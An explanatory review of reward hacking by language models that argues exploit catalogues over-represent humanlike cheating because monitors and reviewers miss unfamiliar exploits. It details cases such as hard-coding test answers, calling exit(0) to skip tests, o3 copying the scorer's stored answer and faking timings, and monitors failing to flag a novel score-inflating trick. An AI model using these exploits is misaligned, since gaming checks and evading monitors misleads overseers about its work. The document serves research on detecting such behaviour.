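# Recognizability bias in catalogues of reward hacking by language models

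## What reward hacking is and why the language-model cases look humanlike

Reward hacking is behaviour by an AI system that raises its score on a task without the progress the score is meant to measure. For example, a program may pass its tests only because the AI system that wrote it put the answers to those tests in the code. Each such case is called an exploit. Researchers first collected exploits from small systems that learned to play video games or move simulated bodies. They now also collect them from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These recent cases closely resemble human cheating. It is not yet known how much of the resemblance comes from the models and how much from the way people and programs pick exploits out of the record.

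### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. For language models, an automatic check often produces the score.

In a small coding task, a model might have to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The task description gives three examples: [3, 1, 2] has median 2, [5] has median 5, and [9, 7, 8, 1, 2] has median 7. The model is not given a correct function. A short program runs the model's function on these three lists and returns 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise.

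That short program is the verifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for models already trained on large amounts of text, explains that verifiers are appealing because many tasks are hard to demonstrate but have results that are easy to check, such as whether a patch to a program passes the tests. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically, describes the training loop in symbols. The model receives a question and generates several candidate solutions a₁, …, aₙ. The verifier V assigns each one a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 for a solution it judges correct and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters are then updated to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

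Suppose the model writes eight median functions. Five give wrong values. Two sort the list and pick out the middle value correctly. The eighth checks whether the input is one of the three lists in the task description and, if so, returns the matching answer (2, 5 or 7) without computing a median. These last three functions earn a reward of 1, and the update favours all of them because the reward doesn't depend on how a function got its answers. *What Broke & Why* calls such rewards verifiable because a program decides them, and not a neural network "that can be fooled". But the eighth function shows that a program can be fooled too.

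### Two scores for one attempt

The proxy score is what the verifier reports, and the true score is how well the attempt did the intended task. The eighth function has a proxy score of 1, but its true score is about as low as possible because the function is useless on all but three lists.

Developers can estimate the true score with held-out tests, further tests of the same task that the model never sees. Suppose there are ten held-out lists, five of odd length and five of even length. The eighth function fails on all ten. The score gap is the proxy score minus the true score, which here is 1.

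A gap is only a reason to look closer. A ninth function might sort the list and return the middle element but have no rule for lists of even length. The three visible tests all use lists of odd length, so the function passes them, but it fails five of the ten held-out tests. Its gap of 0.5 comes from a bug that the visible tests happened not to cover, not from a trick.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a case where the numbers give no help at all. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to reconcile six delivery orders, and it could see a score for the fraction it had completed. Kezendirane scripted three episodes:

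- In one, the agent worked through all six orders but got two quantities wrong and left one entry without evidence.
- In another, it reconciled three orders and marked all six as complete.
- In the last, it reconciled three and removed the other three from the list that counted.

All three episodes had a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5, so the gap was 0.5 in each. To separate them, Kezendirane undid the suspect action in the final state and computed the visible score again. The score stayed at 1.0 for the honest failure and fell to 0.5 for the other two.

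### The record of an attempt

Telling a trick from a bug usually requires reading what the system did. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the system's reasoning, actions, outputs and score. For the median task, it might contain a few lines of planning, a draft, a test run, an error message, a second draft and a final score of 1 or 0.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can include explicit plans for reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found passages, written by one of OpenAI's reasoning models during training, that described a real solution as hard and then laid out a way around the tests.

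Training runs produce too many trajectories for people to read them all, so developers use a monitor, often another language model, to read them and flag suspected exploits. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor and prompted it to look for evidence of hacking or skipped tests.

### Three recent exploits and two old ones

The eighth median function is an example of hard-coding, probably the plainest exploit recorded for language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists hard-coding as an example of reward hacking, in a passage that Taucher (2025) quoted on a forum for the proof assistant Lean. Anthropic had noticed that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to hard-code, typically after several attempts at a general solution had failed.

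Baker and colleagues recorded a cruder trick by an agent that had to add features to software so that a set of tests would pass. The agent found that it could call `exit(0)`, which ends a program and reports no error, and a bug in the training environment let it exit before all the tests had run. In a typical task, this would mean writing a function that ends the program as soon as the first test calls it, with the verifier counting that exit as a pass. The trick spread to nearly every training environment, and its rate fell only when the team patched the bug. In the same run, the agent also wrote code that opened the test files and copied out the expected values.

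The third case is like reading the answer key to a test. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program compared the routine's output with a correct answer that it had already computed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 wrote code that searched the functions still running, found the stored answer and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. A comment in the code labelled this the "shortcut path".

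The older cases come from classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from scratch, with no prior training on human text. In the most famous case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

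The other case is a simulated robot that had to learn to walk, described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked because of a bug in the simulator. Exploits of this type turn up when a simulator only approximates physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another from a hide-and-seek game at OpenAI, where seekers surfed on top of boxes because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the floor.

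### The student and the accident

Teachers would recognise the first group from things pupils do, such as memorising last year's answers, slipping out before the difficult part of the exam, or getting hold of the marking sheet. They have no word for hooking one's legs together and sliding, because it doesn't resemble anything pupils do to get better marks.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) distinguishes early algorithms, which found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident", from modern agents, which "often cheat". METR's reason for the distinction is that the CoastRunners agent did not know what a race was, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong, whereas a modern language model can describe what its users want. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to take the scorer's answer fitted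 the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably maintained that its exploits were what the user had intended.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured this awareness in machine-learning tasks that each contained an optional shortcut the researchers had planted. Six of the seven agents tested showed awareness of the shortcut in 88.4% to 100% of their reward-hacking runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47.1% of its reward-hacking runs. However, the researchers measured awareness only in runs that two judges had already agreed to call reward hacking, so an exploit that nobody had planted and no judge recognised could not lower the percentages.

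The contrast also has exceptions on both sides. Dharna and colleagues, who gathered 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, include a robot claw from classical reinforcement learning that was supposed to grasp objects while a person judged its success on a screen. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, which would be fraud if a person did it. They also describe a GPT language model that OpenAI researchers trained to write text with positive sentiment. It ended up steering every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. Rogero describes a similar case from 2026, in which ChatGPT models developed a fixation on goblins because a reward model for a "nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Neither behaviour resembles what students usually do to get better marks.

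In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared reward hacking to a student copying homework. The comparison predates the language-model cases it now seems to fit best, and they used it to explain the whole phenomenon, including the sliding robots.

### The exploits, or the exploits somebody noticed

Still, most readers who compare the well-known language-model cases with the well-known classical ones will quickly see the difference. In Dharna and colleagues' account, the newer models shift exploits away from low-level quirks of an environment and towards meaning and social convention.

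Language models may cheat as people do because they learned from human text, which is full of cheating. Their exploits may also seem humanlike because people more easily recognize the ones that resemble human cheating. Every case in the comparison is one that somebody noticed. A reader who finds hard-coded answers recognizes them at once as cheating, but may mistake an exploit with no human counterpart for a bug, an odd style, or honest work. If that happens often, a collection of known exploits will look more human than the full set of exploits does. This distortion is called recognizability bias, and it leaves open whether the contrast holds for exploits in general or only for those that were noticed.

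Some evidence supports the second reading. Kezendirane also scripted an exploit that the monitor's prompts did not name, in which the agent raised the fraction of completed orders by adding unrequested orders and completing them. The monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught all ten scripted examples of the two exploits that its prompts did name. It flagged none of the five episodes with added orders, and none of 25 more in a repeat of the test, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. It missed them even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the visible score without real progress. The test shows that a monitor can describe an exploit correctly without flagging it, but it covered only one monitor and one invented exploit, so it doesn't show how common such misses are in real training.

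The question here is what share of models' exploits resemble human cheating, which is separate from how often models hack. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks and in every run on one task from another collection, and Rogero reports that studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more often. If exploits of every kind doubled, the rate would double but the humanlike share would stay the same. Missed exploits can distort both measures. METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found, and METR warned that its totals may be a significant underestimate. For estimating the humanlike share, missing exploits of every kind in equal proportion matters much less than missing mainly the strange ones.

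People who treat a catalogue of known exploits as a representative sample of all exploits will build tests and monitors for hard-coded answers and stolen answer keys, and will assume that a decline in those means a decline in reward hacking overall. But if the known exploits look humanlike because people notice that kind more easily, these defences aren't designed to find the others, and training will keep rewarding them.

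## What counts as an exploit and what makes one recognizable

To measure what share of exploits resemble human cheating, researchers have to decide which trajectories contain an exploit and then which of those exploits resemble cheating. People tend to make both decisions at once, calling a behaviour an exploit because it looks like cheating. If a catalogue's entries are chosen this way, some of the measured resemblance comes from how they were selected.

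### Exploits defined by how they look

Under an appearance definition, a behaviour is an exploit if it looks like a hack to a reader. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who has kept a public list of examples since 2018, accepts behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". That rule is reasonable for a list used to explain the problem to newcomers, since a merely poor solution wouldn't illustrate it. But whether something is clearly a hack depends on the reader, and a behaviour that raises the score without anyone finding it suspicious doesn't qualify, however large its effect.

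Language models now make the same kind of judgement. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks for agents, GPT-6 Astra rates how suspicious each run is on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.3 marks an attempt, which includes looking around for solution files. A rating of at least 0.85 marks an exploit, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. The strictest label, "successful exploit", also requires that the agent won the reward. This adds a test of effect, but only for runs already rated suspicious, so an agent that wins the reward by a trick GPT-6 Astra finds unremarkable gets no label.

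### Exploits defined by what they do to the score

The alternative is to ignore how a behaviour looks and ask what it did to the score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this kind. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J₁(π) for the true score that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its average proxy score. The two scores are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

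J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Intent, deception and appearance play no part.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

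Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two scores are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. By that standard almost any verifier in use is hackable, though they add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

The definition also can't identify individual exploits. In the median task, suppose one policy always writes a function that crashes on one-element lists but is otherwise correct. It fails the visible test on [5] and gets a proxy score of 0. Another policy always writes a function with no rule for lists of even length, which is right about half the time but gets a proxy score of 1. The verifier gives the worse function the higher score, so the scores are hackable, even though both functions contain only honest bugs.

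The repair test that Kezendirane used on the delivery orders labels single episodes. The visible score in that study was the number of orders marked complete divided by the number on the agent's list.

A labelling program replayed each episode in a fresh simulator and checked that it ended in exactly the recorded state. During the replay it looked for two actions: removing a required order that was still unresolved, and marking an order complete when no entry cited genuine evidence for it. It then repaired the final state, by putting removed orders back or clearing the unsupported marks, and computed the visible score again. An episode was a successful exploit only if the original score was strictly higher than the repaired one. For the three scripted episodes with equal score gaps, the arithmetic is:

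| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Visible score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, three of them with errors, and marked all six complete | 6/6 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Reconciled three orders and marked all six complete | 6/6 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Reconciled three orders and took the other three off the list | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

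The repair undoes nothing in the honest episode, because every completion mark is based on an entry supported by real evidence, even where the quantity is wrong.

Each repair covers one trick that somebody has thought of. In the exploit with added orders, an agent that has finished two of four required orders adds and completes two unrequested ones, which raises its score from 2/4 (0.5) to 4/6 (about 0.67). Neither repair in the table affects this, so Kezendirane wrote another that removes every unrequested order from the list. With an effect definition, the verdict doesn't depend on the reader's idea of cheating, but a person still has to choose which action to undo, and people will think first of the tricks they know.

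### What the choice does to the humanlike share

If exploits are defined by their appearance, the claim that they look like cheating is partly true by definition. It isn't entirely so, because a behaviour can look like a hack without looking like anything a person would do. Krakovna's list has such cases, including an agent that found a bug in the video game Q*bert that makes the platforms blink and gives the player millions of points. The definition biases the result more when the reader has a narrower idea of a hack. For example, a judge model told to look for edited tests and copied answers will return mostly humanlike exploits.

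Before comparing two figures, researchers therefore need to know which rule produced each. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state their rule for judging exploits and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Closing the loophole is a test of effect, and few readers could guess the result from how a trajectory looks.

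### Four meanings of "humanlike"

Calling an exploit humanlike can mean at least four things. The exploit may be legible, in that a competent reader can state how it works after seeing the trajectory. It may be familiar, in that it matches a known form of human cheating. The model may have stated it in its own reasoning. Or the model may have picked it up from something people wrote.

These properties don't always occur together, since any two columns in the table below differ in at least one row. They are easy to mistake for one another because they seem to go together in the best-known language-model cases.

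| Exploit | Legible | Familiar | Stated | From human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 takes the scorer's stored answer | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| An evolved program deletes the answer files | yes | yes | no | no |
| Simulated swimmers twitch to gain free speed | yes | no | no | no |
| A language model answers only "Solution" | yes | no | no | the words, at least |
| An image model hides a photograph in a map | no | yes | no | no |

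The example of the deleted answer files comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that evolve. GenProg repairs faulty software by making random changes to it and breeding from the versions that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target output stored in text files. One candidate happened to delete those files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the tests gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

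GenProg did what we would call destroying the answer key if a person did it, but it had not been trained on any text about exams. In another case, digital organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they received the inputs of a test that removed fast reproducers, which Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead". Random variation and selection can evidently produce exploits that look like cheating, so this resemblance alone doesn't show that an exploit came from human text.

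The same collection includes swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulator that calculated motion only approximately. The errors grew when something moved fast, so creatures that twitched small body parts accumulated errors that propelled them through the water at high speed. This exploit is easy to understand once explained, but it doesn't resemble any way that pupils cheat to get better marks.

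*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a judge model compared each of a language model's answers with a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving problems and began to submit only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The openers come from human text, where many worked answers start that way. But submitting an opener alone isn't a known way to cheat, presumably because no teacher would give marks for it.

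The hidden photograph is the opposite case, familiar but not legible. Dharna and colleagues retell how an image model called CycleGAN had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A map has no room for every detail, so the model hid the missing ones in a pattern too faint to see. It perfectly restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. The trick is familiar because people have long smuggled notes into exams in invisible ink, but someone reading the maps would not have noticed it.

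Whether a model states its exploit is a separate matter. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, models explicitly justified many of their exploits in the chain of thought. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies what it calls implicit reward hacking, in which plausible but made-up reasoning completely masks the exploit.

Stated reasoning also makes an exploit easier to notice. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 exploit trajectories and had GPT-5.4 rate them with and without the agent's commentary, keeping the actions the same. At a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of exploits with the commentary and 44% without it.

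Familiarity is the hardest of the four to determine because it depends on how the exploit is described. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports what it calls a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is familiar to teachers if described as pretending to have looked something up, but not if described as doing arithmetic in a browser.

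Older cases can also be described in more than one way. Dharna and colleagues report that agents in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and won the fight for them. One could call that a software quirk or compare it to paying someone else to sit an exam. The twitching swimmers, which exploited small arithmetic errors, have something in common with a clerk who skims fractions of a cent. A determined reader can find a human counterpart for nearly any exploit. Measuring the share of exploits that are familiar therefore requires fixing the list of human counterparts, and how closely an exploit must match one, before looking at the cases.

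### Cases that strain both definitions

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They class hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking, but put heuristic solutions in a separate category. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. They call this misaligned behaviour, but allow that it might be a "best effort" by an agent that couldn't find a proper solution.

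Whether heuristics count as exploits matters a great deal for the totals. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers on 2.1% and wrote heuristics on 20.7%, so its exploit rate is 2.1% without heuristics and 22.8% with them. Bercovich and colleagues, by contrast, count a "trivially simple method that happens to pass" as an exploit, and list 339 trajectories of this kind. But their prompt told the models to look for ways past the verifier, so these methods are less likely to be best efforts at the task.

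Judging solutions by their effect narrows the dispute over what counts as an exploit but doesn't end it. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions, 24 failed at least one visible test, so a verifier that gives reward only for a full pass would have given them none. Three others passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones, and the remaining three passed all the tests.

For those last six, deleting the line that returns 0 would lower the score, but so would deleting a line of legitimate code. A repair has to undo something that contributed no real progress, and whether returning 0 is progress depends on the task. It is progress if the task was to be right on most inputs, but not if the task was to write a general method. The classification therefore depends on what the developer wanted, which the developer can at least tell us, rather than on what the behaviour looks like.

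Some behaviour looks like cheating but does not change the result. In one *EvilGenie* run, Google's Gemini edited a test script, and Gabor and colleagues labelled the edit reward hacking, although the submitted program was also correct under the original script. In 60 unscripted episodes from Kezendirane's study, the agent attempted a known exploit 14 times, but only 12 of those attempts raised its score.

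The median task makes honest bugs and overfitting easier to sort out. Deleting the stored answers from the hard-coded function lowers its visible score from 1 to 0 and leaves its held-out score at 0, so the visible score came from those answers. Adding the missing rule to the function that mishandles lists of even length raises its held-out score from 0.5 to 1 but leaves its visible score at 1, so the bug contributed nothing to the visible score.

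Overfitting lies between the two. A model might add a special case each time a visible test fails. One special case returns the only element of a one-element list as its median, which is a true rule. Another returns 7 for any list beginning with 9, which just encodes the answer to a visible test. Removing either one lowers the visible score, but only removing the true rule can lower the held-out score, and it does so if a held-out list has one element. This comparison needs held-out tests that really differ from the visible ones. The three heuristics that passed every test did so because the tests covered the problem's possible inputs poorly.

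Correct answers can be even harder to classify. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks at models that answer science questions by guessing a result and checking it without deriving it, which would not usually be considered fraud if a physicist did it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. If the intended task was to produce the answer, the score gap is zero and there is no exploit, but the same trajectory is an exploit if the task was to produce sound reasoning, which *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* includes in the true reward.

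Some behaviours raise the score but hardly anyone would call them cheating, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for the "nerdy" persona favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This comparison resembles a repair carried out over many outputs at once, although the outputs may have differed in other ways too. The goblins look like a verbal tic, but their effect on the score arguably makes them an exploit, unless one thinks that mentioning a goblin really does make an answer nerdier.

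The repair method has a different weakness with the bare "Solution" answers. Deleting the word and scoring the empty answer leaves most of the unearned score in place, because the fault lies with the judge and the model mainly just stopped answering the questions. On one collection of questions, the type of judge used in that training run accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a single blank space about 50% of the time. When an exploit consists of leaving something out, there may be no action to undo, and the repair has to replace the verifier.

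### The objection from honest error

Judging by effect alone counts an honest mistake as an exploit whenever it raises the score. In Kezendirane's study, an agent that marks its orders complete too early because it misunderstands "complete" gets the same label as one that does it to inflate the score, since the labels describe behaviour, not intent. Many of these mistakes look nothing like cheating, so counting them as exploits could bias the humanlike share downward, much as defining exploits by appearance biases it upward.

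The repair test already removes much of the problem. In the same 60 episodes, 29 honest failures had visible scores above their true progress. The coding benchmark SpecBench's rule, which treats every such gap as reward hacking, would have added all 29 to the 12 successful exploits. The repair test excluded them because undoing a known manipulation would not have lowered their scores.

Some mistakes that earn reward will still count as exploits. Their origin matters little for training, because the update reinforces whatever earned the reward. GenProg's deletion of files, for example, started as a random change to a program. If an exploit required intent, we would have to exclude that case, the sliding robot and the boat going round in circles, which would leave no cases to compare with those from language models.

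Requiring intent would also make the definition depend on recognizability again. The usual evidence of intent is what a model writes in its reasoning, so an exploit would count only if the model explained it. Intent still matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model is dishonest rather than whether its verifier is broken. Researchers can record intent separately for each exploit, though they will often have to mark it "unknown".

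## How exploits get into catalogues and how the steps change the mix

Suppose a model writes the hard-coded median function during a training run of a million attempts and receives a reward of 1. For this exploit to appear in a catalogue, a developer or a monitor has to select that trajectory for review. The reviewer then has to recognize that the function got the reward without computing the median. After that, someone has to file the case under a heading such as "hard-coded answers", and someone has to publish it.

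Most exploits probably drop out before they reach a catalogue, and the humanlike share changes if familiar and unfamiliar ones drop out at different rates. That could happen at every step. A monitor whose prompt names only familiar exploits tilts the choice of trajectories toward them. A reader without specialist knowledge may mistake a brittle trick for good engineering. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) mention a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR saw agents freeze parts of the model, or stop training as soon as they hit the target, and needed the contest's human maintainer to tell these brittle gains from legitimate ones. A cataloguer who has no heading for a case may put it under the nearest one or leave it out. People also tend to publish what they expect readers to find interesting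 or alarming.

### How unequal recall changes the odds

Let F be the number of familiar exploits in some set of trajectories and U the number of unfamiliar ones. Let p be the recall on familiar exploits, meaning here the share that get all the way into the catalogue, and q the recall on unfamiliar ones. On average the catalogue will contain pF familiar entries and qU unfamiliar ones. Dividing one by the other gives

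pF / qU = (F / U) × (p / q).

The odds of familiar to unfamiliar exploits in the catalogue equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two recalls. If 700 exploits are familiar and 300 are not, with recalls of 0.9 and 0.2, the catalogue will have 630 familiar entries and 60 unfamiliar ones. A reader will conclude that 91% of exploits look like human cheating, when the true figure is 70%.

| Exploits that occurred (familiar : unfamiliar) | Recall on each | Catalogue entries | Familiar share of entries |
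|---|---|---|---|
| 700 : 300 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 630 : 270 | 70% |
| 700 : 300 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 630 : 60 | 91% |
| 500 : 500 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 475 : 25 | 95% |
| 700 : 300 | 0.9 and 0 | 630 : 0 | 100% |
| 700 : 30,000 | 0.9 and 0 | 630 : 0 | 100% |

The last two rows have identical catalogues. When recall on unfamiliar exploits is zero, the catalogue gives no information about how many occurred, and collecting more entries in the same way doesn't help.

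For an even split to look like 95 to 5, the recall ratio has to be 19. A single careless reader is unlikely to produce a ratio that large. But overall recall is the product of the shares of exploits that survive each step, so the ratios multiply too. Four steps that each favour familiar exploits by a factor of about 2.1 are enough to reach 19.

The same arithmetic limits how much the bias can explain. Suppose 95% of a catalogue's entries look familiar, and the recall ratio is 4.5 as in the example with 630 and 60. Dividing the catalogue's odds of 19 to 1 by 4.5 gives true odds of about 4.2 to 1, so 81% of the exploits really are familiar. A moderate bias exaggerates how humanlike such a catalogue looks, but is far from enough to produce that look. Selection could account for most of it only if the recall ratio were well above 4.5, or if a set of unfamiliar exploits had recall near zero.

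The relation holds only if cataloguers sort the entries correctly and give each exploit its own entry. If they file 20 of the 60 unfamiliar cases under a familiar heading, the catalogue will have 650 familiar entries and 40 unfamiliar ones, or 94% familiar, even though no more exploits have been left out. Some lists give only one example of each trick. If the 630 familiar cases are repetitions of 20 tricks and the 60 unfamiliar ones involve 15, such a list will have 20 familiar entries out of 35, or 57%, compared with 91% for an accurate list of all 690 cases.

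### The same problem in medical testing

Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983 in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. Doctors often have a cheap test and a definitive one, such as a biopsy, that is too expensive or unpleasant to give everyone. They reserve the definitive test for people who test positive on the cheap one, then use the results to judge how accurate the cheap test is.

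Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 60 people with the disease and 90 people without it. Only these 150 people get biopsies, which find the 60 cases. Every known patient had a positive test, so the test seems to catch everyone, but its true recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is 60%.

Begg and Greenes's correction requires doctors to also biopsy some of the 850 people with negative tests. Suppose they biopsy 85 of them and find 4 cases. Pooling all the biopsies gives a recall of 60 out of 64, or 94%, which is still far too high. The correction scales up the cases found among the negatives. Doctors checked a tenth of that group, so the 4 cases stand for about 40, and the estimate becomes 60 out of 100. This works if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result and other recorded facts, such as age. If the doctors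 picked people who looked unwell, the 4 cases would stand for fewer than 40.

A monitor corresponds to the screening test, and the definitive check is usually a person who reads the flagged trajectories. The analogy understates the bias in catalogues, because a biopsy can find a tumour that the screening test could not detect, whereas a person reading a trajectory may overlook the same strange exploits as the monitor. Checking some unflagged runs therefore corrects only for exploits that the monitor misses but the reviewer notices.

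### Exploits made to order

Some catalogues leave out unfamiliar exploits before any model has run. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe TRACE, a dataset from the evaluation company Patronus AI, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They first extended an earlier taxonomy to 54 kinds of hack by adding behaviours that other papers had reported. They then gave this list to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote long conversations between a user and a coding agent in which one of these hacks gradually emerged.

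Automatic validators then rated how realistic each conversation was and how detectable its hack was, and the team used these ratings to choose samples for human review. Three software engineers accepted about 81% of the samples they reviewed. They rejected more in subjective categories such as "complexity gaming", where a solution manipulates measures of how complicated the code is. The final set has 517 trajectories, including 249 harmless ones for comparison.

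Exploits outside the 54 categories were almost entirely excluded, so the list filtered out far more than the reviewers did. The reviewers' rejections may still have changed the mix a little. Reviewers reject conversations that contain no hack as well as those whose hack is hard to recognise, and the acceptance rate doesn't separate the two. However, subjective categories aren't necessarily unfamiliar, and the reviewers rejected only about one sample in five.

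Deshpande and colleagues tried to avoid obvious cases. They told the generator to write hacks that a reader could detect only by thinking critically, let it search the web for realistic problems, and covered more than 37 fields of engineering. These instructions probably made the hacks subtler, but they gave the generator little reason to make them strange, since it was still working from the list. This matters little for testing monitors on hacks with known labels, which is what TRACE was built for, but it becomes a problem if somebody reads the 54 categories as a survey of what models do.

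Most of the trajectories in HackBench, the dataset in *Aligning Autoresearch*, contain planted hacks, although the team wanted natural ones. Li and colleagues ran agents on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In early experiments the agents rarely hacked if the instructions forbade it, and their hacks were of only a few types, such as inventing results and picking the luckiest random seed. So the team drew up eight categories of hack and had another model, GLM-5.2, insert commands that carried out a hack from one of them into existing transcripts and edit the later outputs to match. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The benchmark has 128 synthetic trajectories and 41 natural ones.

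The small range of natural hacks could mean that the agents had a small repertoire, or that those who read the transcripts recognised only a small part of a larger one. Planting hacks from a taxonomy can't show which is true. For the natural cases, the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen each transcript in eight pieces before people audited the results. They chose this arrangement because it had the highest recall of those they tried in a pilot study. That was sensible, but a pilot can measure recall only on hacks that somebody already knows about. HackBench's better safeguard is that it labels which hacks are natural, so readers can at least exclude the 128 planted ones.

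For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, added a request for ways around the verifier, and ran more than 40,000 trials. The exploits they collected did get past a verifier, but the request may favour familiar exploits, because a model asked in English will presumably begin with what English speakers call cheating.

A judge model then sorted the runs into serious exploits, minor hacks, legitimate solutions and runs that won no reward. Only the 395 tasks with at least one hack in this round went on to a second round with more trials, and 331 remained after automatic classification and manual spot checks. If the judge misclassified every exploit of a task as legitimate, the task dropped out of the dataset, along with any exploits that more trials might have found.

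The dataset keeps the second-round runs that won the reward and passed as legitimate. There are 1,216 of them, against 3,632 hacks. They make up 48% of the rewarded runs for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have solved more tasks honestly despite the prompt, or some of its exploits may have looked more like solutions. The counts don't settle this, but the trajectories are public, so readers can examine them.

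### Runs that nobody opened

METR and *EvilGenie* let models attempt tasks without asking them to cheat, so the exploits they record are spontaneous. In both cases, the difficulty is choosing which runs to read and recognising any exploits in them.

METR chose which runs to inspect in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with open-ended scores, staff looked for runs that scored suspiciously well and inspected them by hand. This method works well because a startling score attracts attention whether or not the exploit behind it has a name, but it misses exploits that fail or raise the score only modestly. In the three groups of tasks where the high scorers included reward hacks, staff then read every run and found far more cases, many of them failed attempts.

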